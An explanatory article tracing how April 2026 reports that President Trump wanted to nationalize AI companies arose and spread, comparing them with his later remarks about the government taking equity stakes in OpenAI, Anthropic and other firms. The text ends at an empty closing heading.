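# The Reports of April 2026 That Trump Wants to Nationalize AI

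## What nationalizing AI would mean

In late April 2026, news outlets reported that President Donald Trump wanted to nationalize artificial intelligence, or that his administration might. Trump's on-the-record proposal on June 5 was much smaller. He told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026).

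Nationalization means the government takes both ownership and control of a company or industry, with or without the owners' consent. Commentators have also used the word for binding government orders to companies that remain privately owned, and for government shareholdings that bring in money but give no control. These steps differ in cost, legal basis and effect, and evidence that a government intends one of them is not evidence that it intends another.

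### From seizure to regulation

Governments can involve themselves in a company in at least seven ways, listed here roughly from most to least intrusive on private ownership.

| Form | Who owns the company | Who decides what it builds | Who gets the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The government | Managers whom the government appoints | The government, after it has compensated the former owners |
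| Purchase of a majority | Mostly the government | Normally the government, because it can elect the board | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
| Compelled production | Private owners | The government for the work it orders, the company for everything else | Private owners |
| Golden share | Private owners, almost entirely | The company, except where the government has a veto | Private owners |
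| Minority stake with votes | Mostly private owners | The company; the government votes like any other shareholder | All shareholders, in proportion |
| Minority stake without votes | Mostly private owners | The company | All shareholders, in proportion |
| Regulation | Private owners | The company, within the rules | Private owners, after tax |

The order is rough because the government's control over a company can be out of proportion to how much it owns. Under compelled production, the government directs part of a company's work without owning any of it. In the United States it can do this through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first. A golden share lets the government veto certain decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer, however little of the company it owns. A stake without votes brings a share of the profit but no say in decisions,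 so a strict safety rule may constrain a company far more than a government shareholder does. Governments sometimes take warrants instead of shares. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, and it carries no vote until the holder uses it.

Bug's *Država kao dioničar* collects European examples of several of these forms. France bought out the power company EDF in 2023. Norway holds 67 percent of the oil company Equinor. Germany took 20 percent of Lufthansa during the pandemic in 2020 and had sold all of it by 2022. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, spread over some 9,000 companies including Apple and Microsoft, but Apple is not considered a Norwegian state company.

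People also call fairly small stakes "partial nationalization", and some use the term more broadly. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and security vetoes, and so has already begun in AI. Most large defense contractors would also count as nationalized by this definition, which is a good reason to keep the narrower one. The kind of stake Kalash recommends would not give the government control. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended. It would either take no board seats or give them to independent trustees with a purely financial mandate, and the government would have no special power over what the models produce.

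"Soft nationalization," a more useful term, means government control of a private company's decisions through orders, contracts, licenses or pressure, without ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes it as escalating in stages. The government first requires companies to submit reports and have their models tested. Then it makes some releases conditional on its permission. After that it draws the companies into its own operations, with classified development work and a say over how they allocate their computing capacity. An outright takeover becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis comes. The line between ordinary regulation and soft nationalization is hard to draw. A company that must report test results can still decide what it builds and sells, but it loses part of that decision if the government can hold back a finished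 model.

### What there is to take

A frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable models, owns fairly little physical property that a government could seize. Its central asset is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers. A government with a copy of the file could run the model on any large enough set of suitable chips, and the company would still have the original.

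But a model's weights are soon out of date. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and then GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). By early December its latest model was GPT-6.2, according to *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (International Business Times). A government that had taken only the June weights would have been at least two releases behind within six months.

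To train the next model, the new owner would need very large numbers of specialized chips, in data centers with enough electricity to run them. AI companies often rent this computing capacity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has signed computing contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and three other suppliers that total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Anthropic cannot cancel many parts of these agreements, or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, according to bdnews24.com's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Whoever took over Anthropic would therefore owe these payments, but the data centers would still belong to Amazon and the other suppliers.

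Some of the capacity could also disappear. Finanzen.net reports in *SpaceX-Aktie*, drawing on The New York Times, that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for capacity and that either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. SpaceX and Google own large data centers and rent capacity out, so a government that seized SpaceX would at least get the machines.

Researchers could resign from a nationalized lab. Anthropic had about 5,000 employees when it listed in November, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, and its early December market value was more than $300 million per employee. Leading researchers can command offers in the millions of dollars, according to Christopher's *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*. The Cairo Review predicts that a nationalized lab in China could fall behind if it lost its best researchers,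 even with privileged access to state computing. China's government has far more power over private firms than Washington has. The industry's history gives this prediction some support. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and investors now value it above OpenAI.

A mine or a railway is much easier to nationalize than an AI company because the ore and the track stay in place whoever owns them. A new owner can usually replace skilled miners and engineers who leave without losing what made the property valuable. A hostile takeover of an AI company could damage what the government wanted to acquire. The Cairo Review adds that a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. It expects Washington to stay with indirect methods for as long as it can.

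All of this assumes that the government wants the company to keep producing better models. If it wanted only to stop the company, or to keep others from getting a dangerous model, the researchers' departure would matter much less, because switching a model off takes few experts.

### The companies and their owners

The American developers mentioned most often in this debate are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. When the April reports appeared, only Google's parent company, Alphabet, was publicly traded of these. SpaceX and Anthropic have since gone public.

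OpenAI is still private but plans to list in 2027. Deutscher, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that investors put in $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That valuation may not hold. International Business Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, against an internal outlook of more than $60 billion for the quarter.

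OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its investors' interests. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Microsoft holds about 27 percent, but that only the foundation appoints the board. New share sales since the restructuring have probably reduced both percentages. The foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

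Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its market value reached roughly $1.63 trillion on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, up from the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May. Published figures for Anthropic's value vary widely, mostly because some count only existing shares and others add stock options and similar rights. At the offer price of $83 a share, the first method gave about $1.1 trillion and the second about $1.5 trillion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO, surpasses SpaceX* explains. The December figure fits the first method, and the second gives about $2.2 trillion at the same share price.

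Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, but neither controls it. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company sets out a structure that separates money from power almost completely:

- A single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits.
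- A body of independent trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board through Class T stock, which also carries no claim on profits.
- Members of the public buy Class A shares, with one vote each.
- Business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A but ordinarily no votes.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that all the Class A shareholders together have 49.9 percent of the general vote. A government could therefore buy every share on the market and still be unable to outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. To gain control, it would need the consent of the founders and the trust, or a law that overrode the arrangement. So the second row of the table above does not work for Anthropic as it would for an ordinary company, and a small voting stake would differ little in practice from a non-voting one.

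SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and listed in June. It was worth about $1.9 trillion on December 3, according to finanzen.at's *1 Glaring Reason to Own SpaceX Stock in 2027* (2026), though that figure includes its rockets and satellites. SpaceX too has more than one class of stock. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 8.2 billion Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, and 5.3 billion Class B shares. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has no share price of its own. To take a stake in it, a government would have to buy into Alphabet's search and advertising business as well, or make Alphabet split the laboratory off.

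At these prices, half of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would cost about $2.4 trillion, before any premium that the sellers might demand.

### The policy of 2025

The April reports were surprising because the administration had spent the previous year removing obstacles for the industry. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump said he aimed to sustain "America's global AI dominance", according to *The Great AI Grift*, a hostile account in The Nation. In July he presented an AI Action Plan whose main aims were to build data centers and other infrastructure, sell American AI abroad, and keep what he called "woke" models out of government. Its cover carried the slogan "Winning the Race", and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the plan as a strategy for technological supremacy with China as the rival. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*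 (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the White House rebuffed Republican lawmakers each time they tried to restrain the industry over job losses and child safety. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that nationalization would be "a stark reversal" of the model behind America's success in technology. The administration was more willing to take ownership in other industries. It had turned $8.9 billion of grants to the chipmaker Intel into shares, and by June 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted government stakes in roughly 20 companies.

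## The April 2026 reports and their sources

The reports from between April 20 and May 5, 2026 were about what Trump's administration might do. No known report from those weeks attributes a wish to nationalize AI to Trump himself, whether by quoting him or by citing an aide who had heard him say so. Most of the talk of nationalization goes back to a single magazine article.

That article is Wong and Shroff's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, which The Atlantic published around April 26. It is about how much control the government might take over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from price regulation to outright seizure. Wong and Shroff held a dozen conversations with legal scholars, AI policy specialists and "former Pentagon and Trump administration officials", according to Claw Times, an unsigned news site that quotes the article. If "former" applies to the Trump administration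 officials as well as the Pentagon ones, none of them was still in government. Former officials can explain which options exist and how their old colleagues think, but they are poorly placed to know what the president wants now.

### What The Atlantic reported

The claim closest to news is Wong and Shroff's report that people in the administration talked more about the Defense Production Act after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. Their source is one unnamed person "with knowledge of such discussions", who could be a participant or someone who heard about the talks from a colleague. The description also doesn't show how senior the officials were, or whether they were considering a plan or only mentioning a possibility.

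The claim is still believable, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already threatened to use the act. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 during a dispute over military uses of Claude. Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's analysis in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026). After that threat, it would have been odd if nobody had brought up the act again when Anthropic announced a model that worried the government.

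But the Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company to act. Rozenshtein considers two demands that Hegseth might have made under it: that Anthropic supply Claude without the contract terms ruling out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, or that it retrain the model to remove its restrictions. The second would be a drastic intrusion, but either way Anthropic's shareholders would still own the company. So even if the anonymous source was right in every detail, the talk was about soft nationalization at most.

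Wong and Shroff also mention that several senators had proposed bills ordering federal agencies to explore "potential nationalization" of AI. The word does appear in these official texts, but the bills would only require agencies to study the option. They also came from Congress, so they are evidence of some senators' worries but very little evidence of Trump's.

The article's remaining evidence comes from the industry. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir had all spoken publicly about nationalization in the preceding weeks, and lawyers for the largest AI companies were "paying attention". The lawyers' interest is weak evidence that nationalization was coming, because a company worth a trillion dollars has good reason to pay for advice about a seizure even if it thinks the chance is only one in a hundred.

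Wong and Shroff write that full nationalization is "in all likelihood not going to happen", in a passage quoted by Claw Times. In the version they describe, top researchers would work in the Pentagon's secure facilities and the military would control the computing capacity. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the companies are together worth trillions. Readers who took the article's headline as a forecast would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

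Wong and Shroff thought milder forms of control were more plausible. The government might leave AI companies in private hands but regulate them heavily, like electric utilities, by limiting prices, setting reliability standards and guaranteeing every customer a minimum level of access. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, compared this with cable and telephone companies, where "the government basically says how the providers can do business".

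Claw Times counts equity stakes, board appointments and embedded staff as soft nationalization, a broader use of the term than control without ownership, and calls this "current policy". Its examples are weak evidence for that claim. The government holds a 10 percent stake in Intel, but Intel is a chipmaker. OpenAI itself appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired director of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024, before Trump returned to office. A new Army technology unit took its first four members from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI, but this gave the Army no say in what those companies build.

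The strongest statement in favor of nationalization came from outside the government. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told The Atlantic that "some kind of nationalization becomes potentially imperative" if AI replaces much of the workforce and a handful of companies run most of the economy. The economy was nowhere near that point in April 2026.

### Where the idea came from

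By then people in the industry had been discussing a government takeover for about two years. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a government-led program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The program would be modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Aschenbrenner expected Washington to commit to it fully.

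Aschenbrenner's forecasts have a mixed record, though Wong and Shroff suggest that he "may have been prescient". Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares the essay with events up to May 21, 2026 and finds that most of the forecasts it examines about technology and infrastructure were holding up. Most of the political program had not happened. The labs had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for an AGI project. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so the forecast could still come true. So far Aschenbrenner has been right that people in Washington would raise the question of nationalization, but his forecast of their answer is unproven. He also had money at stake, because he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time the essay came out.

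The executives made their remarks in March 2026, shortly after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Karp spoke at a summit held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argued, using a slur for anyone who disagreed, that an industry that boasts of taking everyone's white-collar jobs and snubs the military is inviting "the nationalization of our technology". Musk replied "Good point" on social media.

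Karp was warning other executives about how they looked to the public and the Pentagon, not reporting anything an official had told him. His advice suited Palantir, which sells software to the military and can build other companies' models into it, so it gains when AI labs accept military work. Musk's interests conflicted. SpaceX, which had just absorbed xAI, is a large government contractor and competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. A threat against labs that refuse the Pentagon would have fallen on Anthropic first, but a general takeover of the industry would have cost Musk a great deal. He wrote only two words on social media, too few to tell which of these he had in mind.

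Altman was more ambivalent. According to Futurism, he had long thought that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but nationalization did not "seem super likely on the current trajectory". Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* presents the first remark alongside Karp's as a sign of shared worry, which overlooks that Altman was partly saying a government project had some appeal.

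By then OpenAI had won the Pentagon contract that fell through with Anthropic, so Altman was speaking as a supplier on good terms with the government. Casey Newton, a host of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, thought Altman did not want nationalization, "at least not right now". He also thought an OpenAI agreement with some protections for Americans might ease pressure on the whole industry. His co-host, Kevin Roose, worried that the dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

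NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that in April 2026 Altman's company, OpenAI, also proposed a smaller kind of public ownership, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. If OpenAI would rather share its profits than lose control, it has some reason to remind people that nationalization is possible.

Karp's warning grew stronger in June. He said on the technology talk show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading labs, and that too many executives were relaxed about it, according to Fortune (2026). He said he had been calling the "titans of this world" for six months to tell them that nationalization was coming. If so, he began around December 2025, well before Hegseth's threat and the Mythos announcement, which makes it less likely that he was passing on news of a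 particular plan. In June he complained about companies that lay off workers, credit AI and enjoy the rise in their share price. By that account, the risk of nationalization came from public anger over jobs and would have existed under a different president too.

### What other reporters found in the same weeks

Several news organizations were covering the administration's AI policy closely at the time, and their sources were better than those The Atlantic had for the talk about the Defense Production Act. These organizations described plans to inspect new models.

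On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to set up a working group on AI oversight. One proposal was a government review of new models. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026), the newspaper cited US officials and people briefed on the talks, and said officials had described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. Those meetings would have taken place within days of the Atlantic article.

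Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the same New York Times report, says that some officials wanted the government to get new models before anyone else, but without the power to block their release. Axios adds that the White House's cyber office was drafting a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. People at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating, and Axios reports that the labs saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". Axios does not name those steps, though nationalization might be one.

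The Wall Street Journal traced the change of mood to April, in a report that the Indian newspaper Mint carried as *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Vice President JD Vance called the heads of the largest AI companies, alarmed that models like Mythos could help attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Officials then asked Anthropic to delay giving more organizations access to Mythos. The Journal's sources also described quarrels inside the administration, where some officials feared that the White House was overreacting and others resented how much control the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had over the response. David Sacks, the White House adviser behind its hands-off approach, said on his podcast that he disagreed with people who were treating the models "like some existential threat".

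These reports are fairly good evidence that there was no serious plan to take over AI companies in April. Officials were telling reporters about disputes as small as who should manage access to one model, so a proposal to seize a trillion-dollar company would very likely have appeared in the same stories, though a few people close to Trump could have kept such an idea to themselves. The White House was also friendly to the industry in public. In early May Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that it would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". A White House official told reporters that talk of executive orders was speculation until Trump announced one.

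Trump had spoken about Anthropic on CNBC on April 21, about five days before the Atlantic article. He said the company was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was "possible", according to Internazionale's *Trump says Anthropic is ‘shaping up,’ open to deal with Pentagon* (2026).

### How the claim grew

Later accounts made The Atlantic's cautious wording stronger. Wong and Shroff had called the Defense Production Act one of many levers that the administration "can pull". Claw Times called it one of several levers that the administration "has explored", which changed a statement about the law into one about what officials had done. An automatically updated news page then summarized Wong and Shroff as reporting that the administration and defense officials were "increasingly exploring options" that ranged up to nationalization. The same summary described the government as "embedding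 federal officials" in the AI labs, but in the examples that Claw Times gives, people moved from the companies into the Army.

On April 27 a site called The Daily Brief published *What Happens If Washington Nationalizes AI?* (2026), an explainer with almost the same headline as The Atlantic's. It described state control of frontier AI as "no longer hypothetical" and opened with a letter in which more than 560 Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse Pentagon contracts for military AI. The letter shows that these employees objected to military work, but it isn't evidence about whether the government meant to take over Google.

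Someone searching for the story at the end of April would therefore have found several pages that seemed to confirm one another. Most of their information about the government's intentions came from Hegseth's threat in February and The Atlantic's one anonymous source. The executives, Karp, Musk and Altman, were not independent sources because they were only commenting on the politics.

Headlines linked Trump more firmly to the word "nationalize" in the summer, after he had spoken favorably of public stakes in AI companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, which pairs Trump with Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed 50 percent public ownership of the major companies. In July the technology blog Techdirt accused Republicans of hypocrisy in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize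 AI Companies* (2026). The two publishers have different politics, but both were attacking the idea and so had a reason to choose the strongest available word. Techdirt objected to "ownership stakes in private companies", which can be far too small to give the government control. The belief that Trump was reported in April to want nationalization probably combines these summer headlines with the spring article.

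### Discussing, being able and wanting

Officials discussed their powers over AI companies. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and the New York Times, Axios and the Wall Street Journal describe officials weighing a review of new models. The only source for renewed talk of the act in April is an anonymous one in The Atlantic, whose account is plausible but uncorroborated. None of these reports describes officials planning to take ownership of an AI company.

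Whether the president could nationalize an AI company is a legal question that an anonymous official's opinion would not settle. Wong and Shroff make a reasonable case that the administration has many ways to pressure these companies. They also say the main obstacle to a full takeover is that the government would have to pay for what it took.

The April reports give no support to the claim that Trump wanted to nationalize AI. To support it, a reporter would have needed a statement from Trump, a White House document, or at least a source who had heard him say he wanted this. The Atlantic's source spoke about discussions within the administration, and officials often discuss things the president has not asked for and may never hear about.

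## What Trump himself has said, and what came of it

Trump began talking publicly about government ownership of AI companies on June 5, 2026, more than a month after the April reports. He has since said several times that the government might take shares in them. When an interviewer asked in September whether he would nationalize the leading AI labs, he said no.

### Altman's pitch

The idea of government shareholdings reached Trump from the industry. In the first week of June NOTUS, a Washington news site, cited two anonymous people in reporting that Sam Altman had proposed it directly to Trump in early 2025 and had discussed it with senior officials from time to time since then, most recently in the previous few weeks. *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*, by Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary of Bloomberg, also cites a source for the early 2025 date, who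 said Altman had suggested that OpenAI and other AI companies donate shares to start a fund. Bloomberg's source may have been one of NOTUS's, but OpenAI could easily have denied the story and instead pointed both news organizations to its published proposal for a Public Wealth Fund.

In the talks that NOTUS describes, the companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the government might pass the returns on to households as a dividend. The sources did not know how this could be done legally, and several warned that there might never be a deal. People had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump*, a report on the president's June 5 remarks. A stake of that size would be far too small to give the government control.

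After the government took its stake in Intel in 2025, Trump said publicly, "I hope I'm going to have many more cases like it." One of NOTUS's sources said Trump had also remarked in private that taxpayers should benefit from AI. Unlike the April articles, this account describes what Trump himself wanted, but it concerns the money from AI, not who runs the companies.

### Aboard Air Force One

On Friday, June 5, Trump took questions from reporters on a flight to Wisconsin. The transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026) shows that a reporter raised the subject of AI, asking whether he was considering government stakes in some AI companies. Trump replied that he had done this with Intel and made the country about $50 billion, and he joked that he should be a stockbroker. The conversation then moved on to basketball, oil prices and a Senate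 confirmation.

Trump returned to AI when another reporter asked whether he had spoken to Altman or other executives about equity stakes. He said there were "concepts" in which "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. He found the idea very interesting and said "we'll look into that". His reasons were that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from it, and that he wanted the country to keep its lead over China. He did not say that the government should decide what the companies build, and he did not present the stakes as a way to make AI safer.

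When a reporter asked whether people would receive dividends, Trump answered "We'll see" and added that a partnership would be "a beautiful thing" and would make them rich. NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’* describes him as considering dividends, which is a generous reading of that answer.

Another reporter mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 50 percent public ownership. "I've been talking about it for the last year," Trump said. He had named no percentage, so "it" more likely meant public stakes in general than the government owning half of each company. NOTUS's account of the talks with Altman makes it plausible that he had been discussing such stakes in private. The reporter asked whether it was odd to agree with Sanders, and Trump said no. He said that many Sanders supporters had voted for him and that on economics "we have certain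 things that aren't that far apart".

This exchange is the source of the "Trump-Sanders plan" that the Competitive Enterprise Institute later attacked. The two men agreed that the public should own part of the AI companies, but they may have disagreed widely about how much, and therefore about whether the government would have any control.

Trump had said he would look into a partnership, but news organizations used stronger words. Lichtenberg's headline in Fortune that day reasonably described him as agreeing with Sanders that it might be time for "partial government ownership". Three days later, NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* said he had "suddenly called publicly for their partial nationalization".

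### The meeting in June

Trump also said aboard Air Force One that he had "spoken with all of" the companies and had scheduled a meeting with all the big ones. When a reporter listed Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, he replied, "They're all coming to the White House probably next week."

The companies' leaders learned of the meeting from these remarks, three anonymous people told NOTUS. By the afternoon of Monday, June 8, the White House had given no time or place for it. A White House official would say only that the White House continued to engage "across government and industry". The next day, the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* cited four people as saying that Trump's claim to be discussing a partnership had surprised some of the leading firms. NOTUS also had four sources for its article, so the two reports may rest partly on the same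 people. Still, if the White House had sent invitations, it could have rebutted the reports by saying so.

The surprise over the invitation does not disprove Trump's claim to have spoken with everyone, because a company could have discussed stakes with him without knowing about a meeting. Stronger evidence against the claim comes from a person familiar with the matter, who told NOTUS that Anthropic had not discussed the idea as of the week of Trump's remarks. In July, both Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a government stake in the company, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). The administration's denial is hard to reconcile with what Trump had said a month earlier. Perhaps he meant that he had talked to all the companies about AI in general, although the question was about equity stakes.

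Trump again promised a meeting on June 10, when the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, questioned him at a bill signing. He said he would see "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly", according to *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (Mitchell, 2026). He also sounded more certain about the outcome than he had on the plane. He said that the companies would be "giving back something to the public", that he thought they would agree to it, and that "the public will become very rich".

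The arithmetic does not support that last claim. At their valuations in late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are together worth about $4.8 trillion. Five percent of that is roughly $240 billion, or about $700 for each of some 340 million Americans. Even if the government took every share in all three companies without paying the owners, the total would be only about $14,000 a person. The companies could grow a great deal, but they would have to become ten times as valuable for a 5 percent stake to be worth even $7,000 a person.

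There is no known account of the June meeting taking place. Trump was on poor terms with Anthropic, one of the intended guests, around the time the executives were supposed to visit. In an interview published on June 19, he told Axios (2026) that he had come to see the company as a national security threat the week before, but indicated that relations had since improved. The dispute may have delayed the meeting, or Trump may have announced one that his staff had never arranged.

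Trump did meet executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the end of September, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source for White House business. The article says the companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security, but it does not mention any discussion of shares at the event. If this was the meeting Trump had promised, it came almost four months late and the subject had apparently changed.

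### Questions about OpenAI, answers about Intel

By July, news organizations were reporting that OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5 percent of the company. On July 2, Joe Kernen of CNBC asked Trump whether this was true and whether he would like other AI companies to do the same. The transcript in Senate Democrats' *Joe Kernen Interviews President Trump for CNBC in the Oval Office* (2026) shows that Trump answered neither question. He talked about Taiwan's chip industry and then about his deal with Intel, and Kernen moved on to China.

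The answer does show what Trump considers a good deal. He recalled telling Intel, "I can solve your problem, but I want 10% of the company." When someone objected that this was not very American, he said he thought it was. Altman's idea had been a voluntary gift, but by Trump's account the Intel stake was a condition of the government's help. AI companies also need the government's help, for example with permits and regulation, and NOTUS points out that resisting a push for shares could lead to a confrontation they would prefer to avoid. An AI company that agreed to give up shares might therefore have less choice than "voluntary" implies.

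Trump's figures for Intel are unreliable. He put the profit at about $50 billion in June and at $60 or $70 billion in July, and said the government had invested nothing. The government had paid for its shares with $8.9 billion in grants. By early July the shares had risen by nearly 400 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which would make them worth about $44 billion. That large gain helps explain why he keeps bringing up Intel when reporters ask him about AI.

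Investors who spoke to Axios thought OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt, meant to suggest that the public would gain from the AI boom just as the technology threatened people's jobs. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favor with the administration. That would fit with Trump's argument in June that Americans would like AI better if they owned some of it. Axios thought a deal would probably need an act of Congress. No other leading AI company is known to have made an offer like OpenAI's.

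### "No" to nationalization

On September 19 Trump wrote on Truth Social that liberals wanted the "decimation, or destruction, of AI". He promised that the government would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, according to Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*. He also announced an "AI Force" to look for bad actors and said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

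Trump directed the promise at people who wanted to slow AI down, and he did not mention ownership. Taken literally, it would rule out a takeover that drove researchers away and delayed the next model, but not a small non-voting stake, because a company can grow just as fast with the government as a shareholder.

Trump made much the same distinction nine days later. Eric Cortellessa and Sam Jacobs interviewed him at the White House on September 28 for TIME, which published the transcript on October 1. When they asked whether he would nationalize the frontier AI labs, he said no, as Stan reports. They then asked why the government had not taken shares in the labs, as it had with Intel. "I might. Maybe I could do that," Trump said. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*, an Italian report on the interview, calls the refusal categorical. It also reports Trump as saying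 that he makes such deals all the time, for the country and not for himself.

This is the clearest evidence of Trump's position on nationalization. He was asked about it by name and could have said "maybe", as he did moments later about shares. Trump often changes his mind, but he is not known to have used "nationalize" approvingly about AI, before or since. His own words were "partnership", "pieces" and "stake".

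The rest of the interview also suggests that Trump does not want to nationalize AI. He had hosted Anthropic's Dario Amodei for dinner the night before. He told TIME (2026) that they talked for more than two hours and that he found Amodei "very smart" and a little different from what he had expected. He warned that regulation could put the companies that asked for it out of business. He named law enforcement as his safeguard against AI companies that did "bad things", saying "I have a DOJ, I have an FBI," according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). If he thinks prosecutors can deal with the industry's abuses, he has little reason to want the government to run it.

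### November

After the midterm elections, Trump softened a little on regulation. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he did not "mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, as long as the rules did not put the United States far behind China. He did not say which rules he would accept.

On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Trump went further than he had in September toward telling the companies what to do. "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," he said at a White House news conference, and he threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that built them abroad. L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) calls this his latest attempt to tighten his grip on the industry. The threat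 is hard to reconcile with the promise not to hinder the industry "in any way", since a company that cannot build in Finland or the Gulf may have to wait longer for electricity at home. He has not yet carried it out, but if he did, the government would be overruling private companies on where to put their most expensive equipment, without owning any of it.

His most recent known remark about ownership concerns Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. On November 24, the day after Nvidia's board brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, the New York Post published an interview in which Trump discussed a government stake in the company. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, he said he had thought "maybe I should do it" but "I didn't bring it up at this point". He added that it was "probably not too late". TGCOM24 had reported in the fall on a planned government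 stake in Nvidia, but by Trump's account he had not raised the idea. The government does take a share of the proceeds from some of Nvidia's chip sales to China under a licensing rule of January 2026, but this does not make it a shareholder.

### The position in December 2026

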